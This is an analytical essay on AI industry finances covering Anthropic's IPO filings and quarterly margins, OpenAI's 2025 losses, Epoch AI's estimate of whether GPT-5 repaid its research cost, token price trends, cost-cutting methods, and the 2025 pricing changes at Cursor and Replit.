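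Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that investors had in effect already converted the notes. Operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash despite a small operating loss, partly because share-based pay counts as a cost but uses no cash. Interest also helped, as Anthropic earned $2.4 billion on its cash and investments over nine months, more than its $1.3 billion operating loss for the period.

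Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. By that count, it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money since its founding. The same pattern goes back to 2025, when the net loss was $41.97 billion, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Since Anthropic still had most of the money it had raised, the $123 billion in losses over eighteen months could not all have been cash.

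### The third quarter of 2026

An amended prospectus in November added results for a weaker third quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives revenue and operating results for the second and third quarters, and subtracting the second quarter from the half-year totals gives the first. The computing costs below are calculated from the half-year total and the growth rates that Strauss and O'Reilly report, 64 percent in the second quarter and 77 percent in the third.

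| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | −$1.67 billion |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$0.97 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | $1.72 | −$0.57 billion |

Rolfes had named the third quarter in advance as the real test. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX, and the full price of $1.25 billion a month took effect in July after a discount. If the ratio of computing to revenue held up, Rolfes argued, the improvement was lasting, and if it reversed, the second quarter had been a matter of timing. It did reverse, though only partly. Anthropic spent 58 cents on computing per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter but still below the 71 cents of the first. (Rolfes called what was left after all computing the "gross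 margin", which is why the June analysis expected 44 percent for the same quarter that contributes to the 85 percent.)

Anthropic mainly blamed $5.0 billion of computing that it bought at short notice for well above its long-term contract prices. If that computing had cost a third less, the third-quarter ratio would have matched the second quarter's, so the explanation is plausible. But costs can rise this way when a company needs more chips than it planned for.

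The other cause was a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Without it, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 percent of revenue, the same margin as in the second quarter.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports an adjusted operating margin of 15 percent, down from 19 percent. The adjustment excludes the donation charge and pay in shares, worth roughly $1.1 billion in the quarter if the 15 percent is exact. Excluding a one-off donation is reasonable, but excluding share pay is more questionable, because employees would presumably want more cash if they received no shares. Mowshowitz cites an earlier press figure of 11 percent for the adjusted margin, which the amended filing supersedes.

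Nolan also found that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million, or about 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue. A company with an 85 percent gross margin can afford such cuts. They suggest that competition was already passing some of the gain to customers.

### Long commitments and customers who can leave

Anthropic typically reserves computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Strauss and O'Reilly compare it to an airline that has leased its planes and has to pay for them whether or not the seats are full. This helps explain the sudden profit in the second quarter, when revenue grew far faster than capacity. But if third-quarter revenue had come in 10 percent lower and costs had stayed the same, the operating loss would have been about $2.3 billion instead of $0.6 billion.

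By the time of the amended filing, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments. Rijo describes the spending as spread over about two decades. Divided evenly over 20 years, the $895.4 billion would be $45 billion a year, not much more than Anthropic's third-quarter computing spending at an annual rate. But the payments are unlikely to be even. Strauss and O'Reilly mention $161 billion of five-year equipment leases with the chip company Broadcom, which alone would average $32 billion a year once all the equipment is in place.

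Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Kahn reports that many of its contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 the company had about $10.8 billion of revenue under contract that it had not yet delivered, roughly $1 for every $83 in its spending commitments as of November. It has been offering discounts to enterprises that sign multi-year deals with minimum payments. Williams (2026) concludes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments, and says demand may already be close to saturation.

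Several things make the mismatch less alarming than that ratio suggests:

- Customers who are free to leave have mostly spent more. Rijo gives a net revenue retention of about 900 percent, which means that the customers of a year earlier were spending about nine times as much.
- Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan.
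- Some contracts have a way out. Cape Fear Advisors found in SpaceX's own prospectus that either side could end the $1.25 billion-a-month agreement on 90 days' notice. At full price, that agreement would be nearly 40 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill.

Anthropic's accounts will also change because it is leasing more of its computing equipment. It used to buy most of its computing as a service and recorded the expense as capacity became available. Accounting rules treat leased equipment more like an investment, with the cost spread over time, so margins from before and after the shift won't be fully comparable, even if the chips and customers stay the same.

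### OpenAI in 2025

The writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's 2025 accounts public, and the *Financial Times* verified them, according to Cape Fear Advisors. They show revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, $39.5 billion more than its operating loss. Most of the difference seems to have come from revaluing financial instruments held by investors, as at Anthropic.

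OpenAI did not sell inference below cost on average. Sevilla and colleagues cite a reported gross margin of 33 percent, which implies that OpenAI spent about $8.8 billion running its models. They also cite a report in The Information that only about $4.5 billion of this went on paying users. If only that $4.5 billion is counted as a cost, the margin is about 66 percent. Free users, who took up nearly half of OpenAI's inference, account for almost all of the difference between the two margins.

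Comparing the two companies therefore requires figures that cover the same kinds of spending. In the table, OpenAI's computing total is the $8.8 billion plus the $8.3 billion that Sevilla and colleagues estimate it spent on computing for research.

| Costs subtracted | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference for paying users | 66% | 85%, if its cost of revenue leaves out free users |
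| All inference | 33% | Between 45% and 85% |
| All computing, including training | −31% | 45% |
| All operating costs | −160% | −4% |

Comparing Anthropic's 85 percent with OpenAI's 33 percent exaggerates the gap in what it costs them to serve a paying customer. Anthropic still does better on every line, and the widest gaps come from training and other overheads. The figures also cover different periods. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent twice its revenue on computing, a worse ratio than OpenAI's for that year.

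About 81 percent of OpenAI's cost of revenue, and close to half of all its costs, went to Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI's computing and owns part of the company. Microsoft and the investment company SoftBank, another shareholder, provided about 9 percent of OpenAI's revenue. The price OpenAI pays for computing therefore depends partly on a deal with its own investor, and may not be what an unconnected buyer would pay.

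### Epoch AI's study of GPT-5

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, have suggested that each model earns enough to pay for its own development, while the company loses money because it is already paying for a larger successor. Sevilla and colleagues tested this on GPT-5. They had no accounts for GPT-5 alone, so they studied everything OpenAI sold between the releases of GPT-5 on August 7, 2025 and GPT-5.2 on December 11.

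They first estimated revenue. OpenAI passed $1 billion a month in July and ended the year at about $1.7 billion a month. Assuming steady growth between those points, revenue for the period was about $6.1 billion. To estimate inference costs, they assigned the period a share of the year's $8.8 billion in proportion to revenue, then added $200 million for other equipment.

Staff costs were harder to work out. They assumed 3,500 employees with an average salary of $310,000 plus benefits, and $6 billion of share awards over the year. They then attributed 40 percent of these costs to running models and the rest to research, because OpenAI divided its computing in roughly that way. They acknowledge that staff time may not follow the same split.

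| Item | Estimate for the period |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.1 billion |
| Inference and related equipment | $4.3 billion |
| Staff who run and support the models | $1.2 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $0.5 billion |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | $0.2 billion |
| Result before research | −$0.1 billion |

The study estimated a gross margin of about 30 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 25 to 45 percent. It estimated an operating margin before research of about minus 5 percent, with an interval of minus 30 to plus 10 percent, so OpenAI could have made or lost money at that level. These figures leave out the roughly 20 percent of revenue that OpenAI reportedly owed Microsoft. At that rate, the payment would have been about $1.2 billion, enough to turn a rough break-even into a clear loss.

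The study first appeared in January 2026. In March, Sevilla and colleagues raised their estimate of inference costs after receiving new information, and they stopped counting free users' inference as marketing. Part of the evidence for the second change was a discrepancy in The Information's reporting. It had described the $2 billion spent on sales and marketing in the first half of 2025 as nearly double the spending for all of 2024, but it had earlier put the 2024 figure at only $300 million. The newer number most likely included free users' inference. Moving that cost out of marketing lowers the gross margin but not the operating margin.

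The last step was to account for research spending. They estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research in 2025, about $5 billion of it between the release of an earlier model, o3, in April and the release of GPT-5. GPT-5 and the products sold alongside it made about $2 billion of gross profit in four months. On these numbers, OpenAI recovered about 40 percent of the $5 billion. At $500 million a month, it would have needed ten months to recover all of it, but GPT-5 was the leading model for only four.

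The $5 billion in research costs charged to GPT-5 is the least certain part of the estimate. It includes some research that went into later models and leaves out work from before April that GPT-5 built on. When Sevilla and colleagues also included GPT-5.2, up to early March 2026, gross profit rose to about $4 billion, but research costs rose to more than $7 billion. They thought three more months might be enough to break even if the true research cost was close to $7 billion.

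OpenAI's audited accounts, published after the revision, look slightly worse than the study implied. Scaling the study's operating costs up to a full year and adding the $15 billion of research gives total costs of about $28 billion, while the actual figure was $34 billion. The payments to Microsoft could explain about $2.6 billion of the difference. The rest suggests that the study omitted or underestimated some costs, so its conclusion that GPT-5 did not pay for itself probably holds. Epoch AI has commercial relationships with both OpenAI and Anthropic, but the result contradicts what the two companies' chief executives have suggested.

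### Whether each model repays its own training

The arithmetic in the chief executives' argument is correct. Suppose each model costs three times as much to train as the last and earns twice its training cost in gross profit the following year. In year 4, the company stops increasing its training budget.

| Year | Training cost | Gross profit from last year's model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
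| 1 | $1 billion | $0 | −$1 billion |
| 2 | $3 billion | $2 billion | −$1 billion |
| 3 | $9 billion | $6 billion | −$3 billion |
| 4 | $9 billion | $18 billion | +$9 billion |

Every model is a good investment, yet the company loses more in year 3 than ever before. In general, if a model cost *C* to train, earns *r* times that amount over its life, and has a successor that costs *g* times as much, the company's result for the year is

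*C* × (*r* − *g*).

If *r* is more than 1 but less than *g*, the losses come from growth, and the company can end them by holding its training budget steady. If *r* is less than 1, each model loses money, and holding the budget steady would not end the losses.

For GPT-5, *r* was about 0.4, so OpenAI's loss in that period wasn't only the cost of developing a bigger model. To recover what it spent developing each model, OpenAI would have had to earn more from it, keep it on sale for longer or develop it more cheaply.

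By contrast, Anthropic's gross profit more than covered its research spending in the first half of 2026. Gross profit was about $13.9 billion. Kahn reports $9.7 billion of "computing and infrastructure costs" for research and development, but that is more than Anthropic's entire computing bill of $8.9 billion, so the figure is probably the whole research budget, including salaries. Subtracting it leaves about $4.2 billion, so Anthropic had no loss on research for the model-by-model argument to explain. Sales, administration and other costs of about $4.9 billion then produced the small operating loss.

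It is harder to tell whether a model company could ever stop increasing its training budget, as the company in the table does in year 4. Sevilla and colleagues compare leading models to infrastructure that loses its value quickly. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5's underlying model within three months, and customers can often switch. If one company holds its budget steady while its rivals don't, its models may stop earning twice their training cost. The zero-sum reading applies best to the model companies here, since some of the training would then go towards taking customers from each other or keeping their own.

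Anthropic's experience gives some support to that view. Its revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 47 percent in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of several of its models and to a strong new model from OpenAI. Seasonal habits may also have contributed, and 47 percent in three months is still very fast. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to rivals unless its AI systems learn to improve their successors. If that is right, much of its research spending is a cost of keeping customers, and the 45 percent left after all computing costs is a better guide to its long-run margin than the 85 percent.

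## Forecasting whether serving costs will fall

A startup's serving costs depend on both the cost of inference and how many tokens each customer uses. The cost of having a model do a given task has dropped very fast, and startups that sell below cost often tell investors that cheaper inference will eliminate their losses. But a forecast that leaves out token use can be wrong even about whether margins will rise or fall.

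### Two rates decide the margin

Suppose revenue per customer stays fixed. If tokens per customer grow by a factor of *g* each year and the price per token falls by a factor of *d*, then serving cost as a share of revenue after *t* years is

today's share × (*g* / *d*)^*t*.

The gross margin is 100 percent minus serving costs as a percentage of revenue. Suppose a company spends $120 on serving for every $100 of revenue, and token prices halve every year, so *d* is 2.

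| Growth in tokens per customer | Margin today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | −20% | 10% | 32.5% |
| 2.5-fold a year | −20% | −50% | −87.5% |

The company gets the same price cuts in both rows. If *g* equals *d*, the margin never changes, however cheap tokens become. If costs start at 120 percent of revenue, the company needs *d* to be at least 1.2 times *g* to break even within a year.

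The formula treats the whole serving cost as tokens, so when token prices fall, it's slightly too optimistic for a company with large hosting or support costs. It also leaves out changes to customers' plans, such as charging more or capping use.

### How fast prices are falling

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye used five benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems, in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. They calculated the cheapest way to reach each score at different dates over three years. In early 2025, scoring 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

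The rate varies with the task and with how long models have been able to do it. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics and 7- to 10-fold on game puzzles. The cost of a given level of performance falls 75-fold a year when models first reach it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that suppliers can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. A startup whose product depends on something models have done well for two years should therefore expect costs to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

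Before this estimate, founders mostly relied on *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an Andreessen Horowitz article that put the fall at tenfold a year. Appenzeller tracked the price of the cheapest model that could score 42 on MMLU, a general knowledge test. In November 2021, only GPT-3 could reach that score, and it cost $60 per million tokens. Three years later, the cheapest model that could do so cost 6 cents. Appenzeller attributed the fall to better chips, smaller models, more efficient software, better training and competition among companies that host open-weight models. He also warned that the rate might slow, because some of these gains are hard to repeat. For example, a supplier can save money only once by storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16.

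Some other measures show much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores and estimated that the price per token, adjusted for model quality, fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The central estimate ranged from 29 to 59 percent, depending on how Zhu handled errors in the quality measure. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. They found that quality-adjusted prices fell 71 percent a year, but the average price buyers paid fell only 17 percent a year.

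The table applies each rate to the company that starts at 120 percent.

| Measure | What stays fixed | Fall per year | Margin after a year, use unchanged | Margin after a year, use up 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, cheapest route | Benchmark score | 92% | 91% | 77% |
| Zhang and colleagues, adjusted price | Model quality | 71% | 65% | 13% |
| Zhu, adjusted price | Model quality | 40% | 28% | −80% |
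| Zhang and colleagues, average price paid | Nothing | 17% | 0% | −149% |
| Zhu, each model's own price | The model | 7% | −12% | −179% |

"Use" means questions of constant difficulty in the top row and tokens in the others. Roodman and Bye's figure can also fall because a model needs fewer tokens to answer the same question, which a price per token doesn't capture. That may explain part of the gap between the top row and the rest. Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but had token counts from only one date and so couldn't tell whether that price had risen or fallen.

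The bottom row matters most in practice. Suppliers seldom change a model's price once it is on sale, so nearly all the decline comes from new models that offer more for a similar price. A company that keeps using the same model saves almost nothing. To benefit, it has to switch to a cheaper model that does the job equally well, and test that customers don't notice the change.

Prices could also be falling because suppliers subsidize them, an objection that a reader named Nils Lehr raised under Roodman and Bye's article. If so, prices could rise again. The sharp fall in Anthropic's serving costs per dollar of revenue counts against this explanation.

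### Ding's argument that bills rise anyway

In a 2025 essay, Ethan Ding described a founder who breaks even on a $20 subscription and expects a 90 percent margin once models become ten times cheaper. The formula gives the same margin if customers' use stays constant, but Ding argued that it won't. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025), on DSHR's Blog, quotes his argument at length.

Ding argued that customers want the best model available, which always costs about the same per token. The tenfold fall applies only to older models, which few people still want. Ding also argued that better models take on longer tasks. A request that once returned 1,000 tokens might now return 100,000, because the model plans, searches and checks its work before it answers.

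Ding put the cost of a 20-minute research task at about $1. At that rate, an agent running 24 hours a day would cost $72 a day, and Ding expected such agents by 2027. Even one $1 task a day would cost more than a $20 monthly subscription brings in. Birchtree's *The cost to run LLM-powered apps is getting out of hand* quotes Ding telling founders who expect models to become ten times cheaper that users "will expect 20x more from them". With *g* at 20 and *d* at 10, the founder who broke even would spend $40 to serve each $20 customer a year later.

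### Checking the argument against 2026

Ding was roughly right about the price of the best models. Appenzeller had already noted that o1, OpenAI's leading model in late 2024, cost $60 per million output tokens, the same as GPT-3 at its launch. In 2026, OpenAI priced GPT-5.5 at twice the rate of GPT-5.4 and charged $180 per million output tokens for the Pro version (simonw, 2026, *GPT 5.5, ChatGPT Images 2.0, Qwen3.6-27B*). Tunguz (2026) reports in *The Unsustainable Subsidy* that Anthropic's Fable 5 cost $50 per million output tokens, that flagship prices fell and then rose again over three years, and that cheap models became more expensive too.

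By contrast, the median price of all models on the market fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, according to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026). The two trends are compatible because suppliers have added many small, cheap models below the flagships. This median is therefore a poor guide to what a startup pays when its customers insist on a flagship model.

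Customers move quickly to newer models, but the speed depends on the work. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model's share of OpenRouter revenue halves within twelve weeks of its launch period. Its share of tokens halves in about nine weeks in programming and seven months in role-play, and doesn't decline in translation. Ding's argument therefore applies best to coding startups, which also have the most publicized losses. A translation startup could probably keep its quality constant and take most of the savings. OpenRouter's buyers can switch models very easily, so customers elsewhere may move more slowly.

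Ding's claim that nearly all demand moves to the best model has held up less well. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a platform companies use to manage spending. Among American businesses on Ramp, the share of use that went to frontier models, the most capable ones on sale, dropped from about 53 percent in early August 2026 to 45 percent by September. Ramp's chief economist said that companies were setting cheaper models as the default for employees. Individual programmers may be slower to economize. *Small Models Have Arrived*, on calv.info, praises the progress of small models, but its writer still almost always uses the most expensive models for coding.

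Models need fewer tokens over time to do the same task. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of an Epoch AI article, describes a model that used 5 million tokens to match a score on a hard mathematics benchmark that had taken 43 million eight months earlier. But companies tend to use better models for harder work. Gundlach and colleagues' *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the newest models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer.

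If the company whose serving cost is 120 percent of revenue gave every customer the newest model for the same number of tasks, even a tripling of the cost per task would raise that figure to 360 percent within a year. This is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary product, because benchmark problems are harder than most customers' requests. Still, the company's future serving cost depends heavily on whether it follows the newest models or holds quality constant.

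Total bills rose in the first half of 2026. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes a report that, according to an internal Microsoft document, the weekly cost of running GitHub Copilot had nearly doubled since January. The quoted passage doesn't include the number of users, so new customers may account for part of the increase. On OpenRouter, weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. That growth also includes new customers, so it is weak evidence of how much each one uses.

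Over the summer, prices and some bills fell. In Ramp's data, businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March and 68 cents in September, a drop of 41 percent. March was a peak, so this exaggerates the longer trend. The 1 percent of companies that spend the most per employee cut that spending by nearly 10 percent in August. Between August 1 and early September, the average price fell 38 percent for OpenAI's models and 22 percent for Anthropic's. If the heaviest spenders got similar reductions, they were using 15 to 45 percent more tokens per employee, but this time lower prices more than offset the growth in use.

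OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent within months of its launch, and Anthropic announced cuts in August. In March, Axios had reported the opposite prediction from May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, who expected model companies to raise prices as they went public because they would need to show profits. Prices could still rise if demand exceeds the supply of chips, and Tunguz cites Alphabet and Amazon as saying in mid-2026 that they could not meet all the demand. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips can thus serve nearly 1.8 times as much of this work per unit of computing power, which should help costs keep falling.

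Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, asks how many uses benefit enough from the most expensive models to justify the cost, and whether those models will keep improving fast enough to stay ahead of price pressure. A startup can answer the first question for its own product by giving some customers a cheaper model and comparing the results. Nobody can answer the second with much confidence, so a forecast should include a case in which customers keep demanding the newest model.

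### Cutting the bill without waiting for suppliers

A company can lower its token bill by changing how its product uses models. Published figures for the savings vary widely, and many come from companies that sell the methods used to achieve them.

**Sending easy tasks to cheaper models.** A company can use a small model or a set of rules to sort requests by difficulty and send only the hard ones to an expensive model. The price differences are large enough to justify this. eChai Ventures' *AI agents* lists OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matches GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. If a company moved 70 percent of its work to a model at a fifth of the price, its bill would fall to 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.2), or 44 percent of the original. The company at 120 percent would then have a margin of 47 percent. This assumes that the cheaper model uses no more tokens and that its answers are good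 enough. Answer quality is easier to check for a coding task with automatic tests than for a legal memo.

**Reusing stored computation.** An AI agent sends its whole history back to the model at each step, so the model may read the same text dozens of times. Caching lets the supplier reuse earlier computation, and charge much less for that part, when a request begins with exactly the same text as a recent one. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps and sends 100,000 tokens of unchanged history each time. At $5 per million tokens, reading that history costs $10 in total. If cached tokens cost a tenth as much, the first reading costs 50 cents and the other 19 cost 95 cents, for a total of $1.45.

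The saving from caching is easy to lose. Slides posted under the name kamilkrauspe put the cost of a miss, when the supplier has to process the text again, at 10 to 20 times the cost of a hit. Stored work expires after five minutes or an hour, so a user can cause a miss by taking a long break. A developer can also cause one by putting the current time at the top of every request, because everything after the first changed word has to be processed again. Ramp's average of 68 cents per million tokens is far below GPT-5.5's input price of $5, which suggests that many businesses already benefit from caching, cheaper models or both.

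**Shortening inputs.** Agents often load long descriptions of every tool they might need and the full output of each tool they use. The same slides cite a case from Anthropic in which the model wrote a small program to call the tools and received only the final result. Input fell from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. Cursor reportedly cut tokens by 46.9 percent on runs that used outside tools by loading tool descriptions only when the agent needed them. The Anthropic case is probably close to the best possible result, so Cursor's figure is a better guide to what an ordinary product might save on similar work.

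The slides also state, incorrectly, that a threefold saving from the format of code edits and a tenfold saving from caching multiply. The edit format reduces output tokens, while caching reduces the cost of input. If input and output each make up half of a company's bill, the two savings together cut the bill to 22 percent of what it was, which is a 4.6-fold saving, not a 30-fold one. Savings multiply only when they apply to the same tokens, as when a company halves its input and then caches what remains.

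**Running open-weight models.** A company can download a model and run it on rented machines, or buy tokens from one of several firms that host it. The Grid, which sells such access, claims in *Commoditizing AI Inference with Instruments* that a blend of open-weight models completed 90.9 percent of tasks on a test of AI agents at a tenth of the cost of The Grid's top tier. The best single model scored 97.9 percent, so the blend failed more than four times as often. If the company could detect every failure and repeat those tasks on the top tier, it would still pay only about 19 percent of the top tier's cost. Any failures it missed would reach its customers.

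A company that rents machines to run a model itself pays for them even when nobody is using the product. At 20 percent use, each token costs five times as much as at full use, so running a model in-house suits companies with large and steady demand. Some, including Cursor, have also trained their own models. Only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp use open-weight or Chinese models, although that figure covers ordinary buyers of AI and may not reflect startups that build on it.

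### When rivals make the same savings

Nearly all of these techniques are public, and every startup that buys from the same supplier gets the same price cuts. Suppose two coding assistants each charge $20 a month and spend $24 per customer on tokens. Both halve that cost to $12, which gives them a 40 percent margin. One then doubles its usage allowance to attract customers, and the other has to match it. If customers use the whole allowance, both companies spend $24 again and return to a margin of minus 20 percent, although neither has changed its price. In the formula, competition has raised *g* until it equals *d*.

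Competition is fairly likely to take this form, because buyers of AI seem to care more about quality than price. Zhang and colleagues estimate that on OpenRouter, other things being equal, a model one standard deviation more capable has about fifteen times the share of use, while a 10 percent lower price is associated with only about a 7 percent higher share. They caution that they may have underestimated the effect of price, because expensive models could have advantages that their data don't measure. Even so, a startup in such a market would have good reason to spend its savings on a better model or a larger allowance.

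Companies pass savings on to customers as lower prices or larger allowances when rivals can copy the savings, customers can easily leave, and at least one rival has enough money to sell at or below cost. Ding's example was a careful company that charges by the token while a competitor with venture capital offers unlimited use for $20 a month. Appenzeller describes a similar effect among firms that host open-weight models, where competition reduced profit margins and prices. Wing VC's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?* concludes that companies with undifferentiated products earn less in any line of business as inference gets cheaper.

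A company can keep more of a saving if the saving depends on something rivals lack, such as years of its own usage data that show which requests a small model can handle. It can also keep more if customers have built their work around the product and would find it hard to switch. Otherwise the benefit lasts about as long as the company's lead. If one of the two coding assistants halved its costs six months before the other, it would earn $8 a month on each customer, or $48 in all, before the larger allowances returned it to a loss of $4 a month. The $48 would cover that loss for a year.

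## Changing prices and seeing whether customers stay

A startup that can't keep its savings on tokens can still change its prices and see whether customers stay. The subsidy was a temporary discount if they stay once they pay close to the full cost, but a large part of what the company was selling if they leave. Between June 2025 and September 2026, Cursor, Replit, GitHub and Anthropic all made at least some customers pay more for heavy use.

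### Why doubling the price may not be enough

In the earlier example, 100 subscribers pay $20 a month. Ninety of them cost $5 each to serve and ten cost $200 each, so the company loses $450 a month. If it doubles the price to $40 and everyone stays, it makes a gross profit of $1,550 a month. But light users get less from the product, so they are more likely to quit. The table assumes that all ten heavy users stay.

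| Light users who stay | Revenue | Serving cost | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $4,000 | $2,450 | $1,550 |
| 60 | $2,800 | $2,300 | $500 |
| 45 | $2,200 | $2,225 | −$25 |
| 30 | $1,600 | $2,150 | −$550 |

If half the light users leave when the price doubles, the company still loses money. The average cost of serving a customer rises from $24.50 to $40.45, because heavy users make up 18 percent of the remaining customers, up from 10 percent. Economists call this adverse selection. Health insurers have the same problem when a higher premium drives away healthy people.

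Suppose the company instead keeps the $20 price, which covers the first $10 of serving cost, and charges $1.25 for each further dollar. Light users still pay $20. A heavy user whose usage stays the same pays $257.50.

| What the ten heavy users do | They pay | They cost | Company's gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use as much as before | $2,575 | $2,000 | $1,925 |
| Cut their use to $50 of cost each | $700 | $500 | $1,550 |
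| Leave | $0 | $0 | $1,350 |

Metering makes the company profitable whatever the heavy users do, as long as the light users stay. Each light user who leaves because they dislike being metered costs the company only $15 of gross profit, and no remaining customer costs more than they pay. But a heavy user's bill immediately rises almost thirteenfold.

### Who pays for heavy use

Pricing methods differ mainly in who pays when a customer uses far more than expected.

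| Method | Who pays for heavy use | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate | The company | A few users cost more than the rest bring in |
| Flat rate with a cap | The company, up to the cap | The keenest customers hit the cap and look elsewhere |
| Credits | The customer, once the included credits run out | Customers can't tell how much work a credit will buy |
| Usage-based | The customer | Bills are hard to predict, so customers ration their use |
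| Payment per result | The company | Hard tasks and failed attempts cost more than the price |

Paying per result suits customers best, since they pay nothing for failures. Suppose a company charges $1 for each customer complaint that its AI resolves, and each attempt costs the company 40 cents. If the AI succeeds 70 percent of the time, each resolved complaint costs 57 cents (40/0.7), and the margin is 43 percent. If customers start sending harder complaints and the success rate drops to 35 percent, each resolved complaint costs $1.14 and the company loses money. The company and its customers also have to agree on what counts as resolved.

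Under usage-based pricing, the customer pays for the model's mistakes, and the seller has less reason to make the product use fewer tokens. Most AI subscriptions now combine pricing methods, typically charging a flat fee that includes some credits and billing for any use beyond them.

### Cursor and Replit in the summer of 2025

Cursor's $20 Pro plan used to include 500 requests a month to other companies' models, with a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counting as two. On June 16, 2025, Cursor replaced the requests with $20 of use at list price, the public per-token price that model companies charge developers. Cursor's *Clarifying Our Pricing* (2025) explains that the hardest requests had come to cost about ten times as much as simple ones, though most users' costs had stayed fairly constant.

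Cursor estimated that $20 covered about 225 typical requests to Sonnet 4, 550 to Gemini or 650 to GPT-4.1. The old plan allowed 250 Sonnet requests, so a typical Sonnet user lost about a tenth of the allowance, while users of the other two models gained a little. Heavy users lost far more. A typical Sonnet request cost about 8.9 cents, so one that used ten times as many tokens would cost about 89 cents, and $20 would buy only 22 of them. The old plan allowed 250 requests of that size, worth about $220 at list price.

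Cursor handled the change badly. It had advertised "unlimited usage", but this applied only when customers let the software choose the model, and some ran up unexpected charges. On July 4 the company apologized and offered refunds for the previous three weeks. In the forum thread *Clarifying Cursor Pro Pricing*, one customer complained that Cursor had cut allowances in half, and another, who had paid for a year in advance, felt stuck with a bad deal.

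The new plan also helped Cursor's margin less than it might have. Cursor sold extra use at cost, so heavy users who paid for more stopped adding to the loss but contributed nothing towards other costs. It also kept use unlimited when the software chose the model. These terms may help explain why Dotan's sources still described a negative margin in August. Cursor's annualized revenue more than doubled by the end of the year despite customers' anger, but that does not show whether the customers who complained stayed.

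Replit changed its prices two days after Cursor. It had charged 25 cents for each checkpoint, a saved stage of its agent's work, and a large task could trigger several. *Replit just changed their Pricing* (zahirbmirza, 2025) reproduces an email in which Replit told customers it would bundle each task into one checkpoint and price it by the effort involved. The simplest requests cost 6 cents, according to Plushcap's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*, which summarizes Replit's own account.

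New users got the new prices on June 18 and existing users from July 2, according to Replit's *Effort-Based Pricing Recap*. On July 11, a calculation error overcharged about 6 percent of paying users for more than six hours, a risk that customers on flat plans don't face. Replit refunded the overcharged users and gave everyone on the new pricing a $10 credit.

A customer in the forum thread *Really not a fan of "effort based pricing"* paid $1.04 for eight minutes of work fixing the agent's mistake. Another replied that the same work would have triggered at least four or five checkpoints under the old system, costing $1.00 to $1.25. So the price had probably not risen much for the first customer, who objected to paying for the agent's mistake.

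The timing of the price change fits the recovery in Replit's margin from minus 14 percent in April to 23 percent in July, but most customers had the new prices only in July. If the margin improved steadily, other causes must have mattered too. Sacra's *Metered Agent Pricing Drives Replit Revenue* credits an earlier move to usage-based charges, in late 2024, with raising annualized revenue from $16 million at the end of that year to $70 million in April 2025. Replit's agent was also new then, so it is hard to say how much of the growth came from the pricing.

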